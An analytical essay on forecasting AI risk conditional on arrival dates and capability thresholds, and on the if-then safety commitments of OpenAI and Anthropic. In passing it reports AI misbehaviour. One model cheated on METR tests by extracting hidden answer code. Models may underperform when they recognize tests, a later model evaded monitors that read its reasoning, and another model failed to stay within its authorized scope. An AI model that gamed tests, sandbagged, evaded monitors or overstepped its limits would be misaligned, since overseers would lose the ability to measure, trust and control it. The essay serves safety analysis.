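Suppose the poster "aog" had claimed, without giving a date, that "if AGI arrives, the chance of catastrophe is X". X would be 22% with the later weights and 52% with the earlier ones, even if aog's view of how dangerous AGI would be in a given period stayed the same. An undated claim can therefore depend on an arrival forecast that readers never see, and if that forecast is wrong, the conditional figure can be wrong too. This problem would hardly affect Pope's claim and would not affect Lifland's much.

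The answers from "sbowman" fall at first and then rise, so a later arrival makes the total worse. This was a minority view. The thread is a small, self-selected sample. Lifland's question also did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement may come from people picturing different systems.

### Conditioning on a date and causing it

A forecaster's estimate of risk can fall steeply with later AGI arrival even if delaying AGI wouldn't make it safer. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about prediction markets, points out that the probability of an outcome given that we observe an event may differ from its probability if we cause that event. AGI's early arrival would be evidence about how AI works and who built it, and that evidence could account for some or all of the higher risk estimate.

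As an invented example, suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the date itself doesn't affect the danger.

| | If progress is easy | If progress is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives early | 80% | 20% |
| Risk, whatever the date | 40% | 10% |

Suppose the risk from AGI is 40% if progress is easy and 10% if it is hard. If AGI arrives early, there is an 80% chance that progress was easy, so the risk is 34%. If it arrives late, that chance is 20%, and the risk is 16%. A forecaster in this world should therefore report a gap of 18 points between early and late arrival. But a treaty that postponed AGI whether progress was easy or hard would leave the overall risk at 25%.

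The forecast risk can even be lower for late arrival when delaying arrival would increase the risk. Suppose an overhang adds five percentage points of risk to late arrival in both cases. The forecaster would still give a lower risk for late arrival (21%) than for early arrival (34%), yet the treaty would raise the overall risk from 27.5% to 30%.

Forethought links late arrival to slow takeoff through a common cause, the difficulty of making improvements. If AGI is late because improvements are hard to make, takeoff is likely to be slow too. But if it is late because governments stopped companies from building it, improvements may be as easy as ever, and takeoff could be fast once the ban ends.

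One forecaster in Lifland's thread ran into the problem when estimating the risk if AGI arrived late. The forecaster expected AGI much sooner than Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median date was then about 2040, and had assumed that the world would probably be fine if Cotra was right. But AGI might also arrive as late as 2042 because of a frightening accident in 2025 and a 15-year ban that ended when North Korea built it, and that world seemed more dangerous. Two people can therefore give different risks for the same year because they assume different reasons why AGI took that long.

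A forecaster can test whether speed itself adds danger by changing only the date and holding the other facts fixed. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* did this for two possible worlds. If alignment is hard and takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, speeding up development lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If alignment is merely tricky and an overhang is the main danger, speeding up raises it from 5% to 50%. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely would put the chance of survival at 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. These numbers are only the commenter's guesses, and someone who believed that more safety research would help in both worlds could reach the opposite result. Still, deciding whether to speed up requires this kind of comparison, which a list of risks by arrival year doesn't provide.

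### When a claim can leave out the date

An author can leave out the date if their estimate of conditional risk would be about the same whenever AGI might arrive. That is true of Pope, and it would be true of anyone who thinks AGI is almost certain to be lethal, or almost certain to be safe, regardless of preparation. The date also matters little when the arrival window is short, as it is for a model that a company expects to finish within a few months.

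Some authors could replace the date with whatever they think makes it matter. If they are worried about a fast takeoff, the condition can be "if AGI arrives and superintelligence follows within a year", and the claim then applies in any decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel similarly asks experts about slow and rapid scenarios. But a condition with more parts is less likely to come true exactly as stated, and it may be harder to tell whether it has.

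When the possible arrival dates span decades and the risk changes substantially between them, the author should give a risk for each arrival period, as Lifland did, along with the weights behind any total. Readers can then see the author's arrival forecast and substitute their own. Anyone who uses the figures to argue for slowing AI down or speeding it up also has to estimate the effect of that change, which depends on the method. For example, a cap on computing power might leave an overhang, while a year of safety testing on a finished system might not.

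## Defining and measuring the capability level

Lifland's question left AGI undefined, and any claim that depends on a capability can have the same problem. Everyone will know when 2070 has come, but people could argue for years over whether AI has reached a stated level. Until they agree, nobody can say whether the claim applies.

### Five ways to define a level

Many definitions compare AI with human workers. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as "systems capable of performing most economically valuable work at or above human level". Small differences in such wording can shift forecasts by decades. In an expert survey the report cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation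 also requires businesses to put the machines to work. On those medians, a warning tied to full automation would start to apply 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task, which could be long after the danger began.

A capability level could be defined by economic growth, for example as "AI that makes the world economy grow by 30% in a year" (a made-up example). Governments already measure growth, and an AI company can't easily inflate it. But Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and growth on that scale would come in the last. An AI could therefore help someone start a pandemic before adding anything to world output. A growth-based definition works better for gradual harms, such as people losing their influence over an economy that no longer needs their work.

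A benchmark is a set of test problems with a scoring rule, and a claim could begin "if a model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" (also invented). ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that the player has to work out without instructions. A score has a date and a number, which makes the condition easy to check. But benchmarks soon become less useful. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. A benchmark also covers less than the ability it is meant to measure. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and no collection of puzzle games could show that a model has that ability.

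METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the "50% time horizon" as the time that "humans typically take to complete tasks that AI models can complete" with a 50% success rate. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Sarma and colleagues use task length as a trigger, proposing that planners drop assumptions of slow progress once AI can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects".

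Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. This is a serious problem for forecasting when a capability will arrive by extending a trend line. It matters less for a threshold, which only has to separate more able systems from less able ones. But Lewis also warns that a measure may misrepresent the ability behind it, and that error can put a system on the wrong side of a threshold.

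The remaining approach defines the level by what AI would enable a person to do, usually a person attempting harm. Holden Karnofsky gives the most careful version.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for a capability dangerous enough to require strong and possibly costly safeguards. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and is married to the president of Anthropic. Companies had already published thresholds of this kind, but without explaining how they chose them. He suggested five criteria:

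- There is a plausible account of how an AI with the capability would endanger society if a company released it widely without special safeguards.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards.
- Without those safeguards, there is a "nontrivial" chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run for the capability.
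- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The criteria about difficult safeguards and early arrival exist because tripwires are for planning. If a company could easily prevent a harm, it should do so, and there is little point in preparing detailed safeguards for something decades away. Someone who only wants to state a risk can ignore both criteria. The requirement for a test is useful to everyone, because an author who can't describe a result that would show the level had been reached hasn't really defined it.

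One of his six candidates is the ability to help someone make a basic chemical or biological weapon. The user has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. The AI must be able to advise this person "as effectively as a human expert in relevant domains". With that advice, the person must have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that could plausibly do catastrophic damage.

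Karnofsky is concerned because few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them would want to, but an AI adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to the adviser. He thinks trillions of dollars in damage is plausible, based on a comparison with COVID-19. The safeguards would be a model that reliably refuses to help and security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model, and both could require breakthroughs.

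The ideal test would be to ask determined amateurs to make and release a weapon, some with the AI and some with only textbooks and search engines. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky suggests harmless substitutes for the hardest steps, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that can't spread between people. A model that passed might still be of little use to a real attacker, but no practical test could then show whether it was dangerous, so he argues that people should assume it may well be. Simpler tests are mainly useful for showing that a model is probably not dangerous. If a model can't answer written questions that any competent adviser could answer, it probably can't guide an amateur through the laboratory work. A high score on a written test, including the virology test discussed later, doesn't show whether it can.

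His definition also depends on the world outside the model. "No AI risk is only about AI," he writes, and strict controls on synthetic DNA could leave an amateur with little chance of success however good the advice. The same model might therefore meet the condition one year and not the next. This keeps the condition close to the actual harm, but nobody can check it by testing the model alone.

### Three time horizons for one model

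In June 2026, METR (2026) published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

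METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last two columns apply invented thresholds of one and two 40-hour work weeks. Two weeks is the shortest period that Sarma and colleagues could mean by "multiweek".

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 40 hours? | Over 80 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
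| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes | Yes |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour estimate reflects how often Sol did the work as instructed. It is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The 270-hour estimate gives Sol full credit for finding answers it was supposed to work out, and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

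The right figure for a claim depends on the harm. If the worry is that AI will replace programmers, stolen answers shouldn't count, because an employer needs working software. But if the worry is that AI will escape human control, the ability to find holes in a test environment is part of the danger, so the score shouldn't treat it as failure. A claim that gives only "a time horizon of two weeks" doesn't specify which figure it uses.

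METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so it relied instead on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion seems reasonable, but someone who had chosen the time horizon to avoid relying on expert judgement would have ended up relying on it anyway.

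### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, also got two very different results on ARC-AGI-3, though with no comparable dispute about cheating. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games. The difference came from the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra keep its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so less is lost. Using the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

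OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July, before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, its oldest moves as well. With both problems fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but the objection is fair because its products keep this information. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the adapter. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its own developer built for it.

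Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness, so a claim that begins "if a model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" applies to it only with the adapter. A claim that begins "if a model beats the average person" would probably apply with either. The scoring compares the number of moves with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%, though that estimate is for the public games and Astra's scores are for a restricted set. Comparisons over time can also mix harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

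For a claim about danger, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A model might also hold back on purpose if it recognizes a test. According to Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't reached a capability level, unless the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

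### A threshold that triggers too late

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can meet it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by speeding up progress so that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time.

Critics say that both conditions come too late. By the time AI is a better researcher than the best people, it will already have been able to do a great deal of research. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would produce 30 months' worth of progress before the threshold was met, and the models could become far more dangerous over that period. They add that the framework lacks a method for measuring a generation of progress and a test for identifying a superhuman scientist.

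Without the requirement for months of rapid progress, one unusually good model could set off a false alarm. Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to meet the framework's lower threshold, "High", so OpenAI would have some warning before Critical. But if the danger comes from rapid progress itself, a rule that requires months of it will be met only after the dangerous period has begun.

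Some critics would prefer a halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has reached two months of human work. This threshold would probably be reached earlier and would be more specific, but it would also be hard to measure. METR's estimates for Sol already differed by a factor of more than 20 at a much lower level.

Anthropic set its own threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen can meet this threshold, whereas OpenAI's requires months of sustained speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the AI 2027 team's November revision, found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, as reported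 in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks it already has.

On these figures, Anthropic is on the borderline of its own threshold and would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. If the companies had asked staff how much more productive AI made them, both multiples would seem to have been passed long ago. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated about 12 times on average. People can do their own tasks much faster without the whole company speeding up as much, because experiments still take time and some of the extra work may not be worth much.

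Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish promised a company analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy. Meeting a threshold doesn't necessarily mean that disaster is close. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

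### A threshold that triggers on a test alone

The opposite mistake is to set a threshold that a model can pass in a test without having the ability in practice. METR's newest time horizons show how this could happen. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results for public models, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

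Models did much worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can check the answer. These tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to contain the work that AI does best.

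Data from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. This suggests that the task length at which agents succeed half the time is no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. If a risk claim sets its threshold at one work week, agents have reached it by METR's figures but are far below it by OpenAI's.

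Naam concludes that charts like METR's are badly misleading about what AI can do now. The OpenAI figures are evidence against reading "a work week" as "can replace an employee for a week". But they are a company's own estimates, and researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a danger requires only the kind of work that agents do well, the benchmark may be the better guide to it.

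Moving a threshold to avoid one of these errors makes the other more likely. A company deciding when to add safeguards may prefer an early trigger, because a false alarm costs it money and a missed danger could kill people. A forecaster who wants a fair test of a prediction has more reason to require real-world ability. Otherwise the prediction might start to apply when a model has only become good at tests, and the lack of a catastrophe afterwards would be weak evidence about how dangerous a model with the real-world ability would be.

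### Moving the level after AI reaches it

Suppose someone warned in early 2026 that if a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, there would be a 50% chance of catastrophe within two years. Astra then scored 99.9% with the adapter. If the two years pass without a catastrophe, the forecaster may say that the benchmark never measured real AGI and predict the same 50% chance once a model passes a harder one.

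If an author moves the capability level in a warning and everyone treats the warning as new, evidence against the author's reasoning is lost. Suppose an observer thought the reasoning was equally likely to be sound, with a 50% risk over two years, or unsound, with a 2% risk. Then two years passed and nothing happened. The chance that the reasoning was sound and nothing happened was 25%, and the chance that it was unsound and nothing happened was 49%, so the probability that the reasoning is sound should fall to 25/74, or 34%. Treating the warning as new leaves it at 50%. A forecaster who replaces a missed 2026 date with 2029, and is as confident as before, makes the same error.

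Sceptics can also change the capability level once a model reaches it. For example, a sceptic might say that AI will be harmless until it can solve unfamiliar problems, then pick a new ability each time a model acquires the old one. That sceptic would never have to reconsider whether AI is dangerous.

An author who warns about "AGI" without defining it can later change the capability level the warning refers to without appearing to. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day look back and say AGI was created at about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Such an author could agree with Brockman if a catastrophe followed, or otherwise cite ARC Prize and say that AGI had not yet arrived.

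When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after seeing the result. It also makes a harder benchmark as models master the last one, which is a sensible way to track progress. But if a warning were tied to whichever ARC benchmark is current, the capability level it specified would rise each time AI got close.

Sometimes a measure does turn out to be bad, and the author should then replace it. METR rejected all three of its figures for Sol when it published them, before anyone could know what the model would do. An author who finds a fault only after two years have passed without the predicted event should count the original claim as a miss and publish the new one separately, with a lower figure unless there is an independent reason to keep the old one.

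## If-then commitments by AI companies

AI companies also use capability levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a company's promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays releasing the model, or stops developing it, until they are. Karnofsky explained this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

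His main example uses the tripwire about weapons advice. Its definition refers to a "substantial" chance of success, which he suggests could mean more than 10%. A developer whose model crossed this tripwire could offer it only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice from it. The developer could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

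The developer needs both safeguards because people could get around either one alone. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get past the refusals. Even if a company solved that problem, anyone who had the weights could train the refusals away. A developer that couldn't provide both safeguards would have to avoid even storing the model, which probably means halting development before the model has the capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when tests show that the capability is near. A separate team would try to break the safeguards, and the company would accept them only if that team failed.

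### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on a date

Suppose the safeguards in an if-then commitment would cost a company $200 million. One director thinks there is a 90% chance that a model will require them within five years, and another thinks the chance is 5%. Before testing costs, the first expects the commitment to cost $180 million and the second expects $10 million. Both can vote for it, the first because they expect it to protect people soon and the second because it will probably cost very little.

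Karnofsky calls this an appealing compromise between people who expect the capability very soon and people who expect it late or never. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, likewise argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off, or nonsense, shouldn't be upset by the policy, because if they are right it will require no safeguards. He has also seen such policies lead companies to hire more security staff, since managers realize that weak security could one day delay the next model.

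The compromise works less well when people disagree about something other than the date. Someone who thinks an AI adviser would add little to a textbook may accept the promise while the capability seems remote, then object when the safeguards are required. Some safeguards also take years to build, so a company may have to start spending on them long before a model meets the condition. And people agree most easily to a promise they think they will never have to keep, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would keep it.

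A company's if-then commitment rests on forecasts that can be true or false, although the commitment itself is a promise that can only be kept or broken. One forecast is the capability-conditional claim that a model with the stated ability would be likely to cause serious harm without the safeguards. Another is that the safeguards would prevent most of that harm. A promise to stop also assumes that stopping would leave the world safer than continuing, which depends on what competitors do.

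Karnofsky acknowledged that this last forecast could be wrong. A company could include an "escape clause" that lets it drop the commitment if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. He also warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies, in the long run, from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

### From a capability to an acceptable risk

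Karnofsky's condition is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which a safeguard is required. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts this with a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

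As of 2024, AI companies had published capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on risk. To relate a capability threshold to a risk limit, a company needs a risk model, which is Koessler and colleagues' term for an account of how, and how often, a capability leads to harm.

Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack carried out with a model's help. Suppose also that ten people a year would attempt one, and that the model's advice would give each of them a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, there would be one successful attack a year on average. The safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to bring the risk down to the limit. The table shows how this requirement changes with the assumptions.

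| People who try each year | Chance of success with the model's advice | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.99% |

Tests of the model can help estimate only the middle column, and only roughly. The number of people who try depends on society, so two companies could agree on what a model can do and how much risk is acceptable, yet need safeguards of very different strength because they disagree about that number. A company can also work backward from its safeguards to a capability threshold. If ten people try each year and the best available safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the company can tolerate a success rate of at most 1%, so it should set its threshold there.

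Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Companies can be similarly tempted to conclude that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, as Anthropic later found.

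### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity as well as for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The word "sufficiently" implies a risk threshold but doesn't specify one. The first version, from 2023, was more specific. As Karnofsky quotes it, OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored High or below with safeguards in place, and could release it only at Medium or below.

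According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at the next level, Critical, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, the finding led OpenAI to test its safeguards and security controls more thoroughly. OpenAI therefore began to respond when Critical abilities became plausible, without waiting for proof.

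Another event makes it hard to isolate the effect of the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

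On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI now believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms from the safeguards could slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

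OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The company may have prepared well, or it may have accepted whatever safeguards it could finish in time. Its framework gives no figure for acceptable risk that would help outsiders tell which.

OpenAI has since released more models at the Critical level. It offers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, only to approved users and organizations, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, are also Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it gave them its strongest safeguards yet. But Zvi points to OpenAI's report that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most,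 though he thinks monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage for now. If he is right, the same safeguards could give a company less protection with each new model.

OpenAI also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A capability threshold wouldn't necessarily detect this behavioural fault. OpenAI now reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

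### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

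The promise led to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the promise. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy made the goal clear to all of them. He is unsure whether that goal deserved so much of the company's effort.

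Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had reached a threshold. In its announcement of the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened its case for action.

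The next levels would have been far harder to meet. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities, because saying they had them could have badly damaged the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

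The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which now includes protection against state-backed thieves. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

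Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all competitors with such a model can show that they have strong safeguards, Anthropic would wait until its own were as strong. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on its models' risks, though it can change the roadmap's goals.

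Many critics called this a broken promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had presented the policy as binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

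The old policy had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later broadened it to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund still fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was firm. They also think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release unacceptably risky models, because breaking a public pledge would have brought more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the risk. But on balance they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a commitment it wouldn't keep.

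The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it had removed the old requirement shortly before it might have applied.

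In November, Anthropic said it might be about to meet the higher threshold. Under the February text, meeting it would commit the company to ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and risk reports with outside review. It would have to delay only in one of the two situations above. OpenAI has already released a model it rates High for self-improvement, so Anthropic would probably struggle to show that no competitor was close. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it made explicit in April.

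### Would a dated promise have worked better?

If Anthropic had instead promised to protect its weights against state-backed attackers by 1 January 2028, and to stop development if it failed, it would have faced the same competitors, lack of regulation and unfinished security as the date approached. It would probably have been just as tempted to rewrite the promise. The retreat is therefore evidence about how competition affects voluntary promises, and hardly any evidence about how dangerous the more capable models would be. Anthropic still recommends the stricter safeguards to the whole industry.

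Using a capability as the condition makes these commitments ambiguous, and a company has more reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold as the safeguards become more expensive. A company under competitive pressure can use a vague threshold to avoid the safeguards without openly breaking its commitment.

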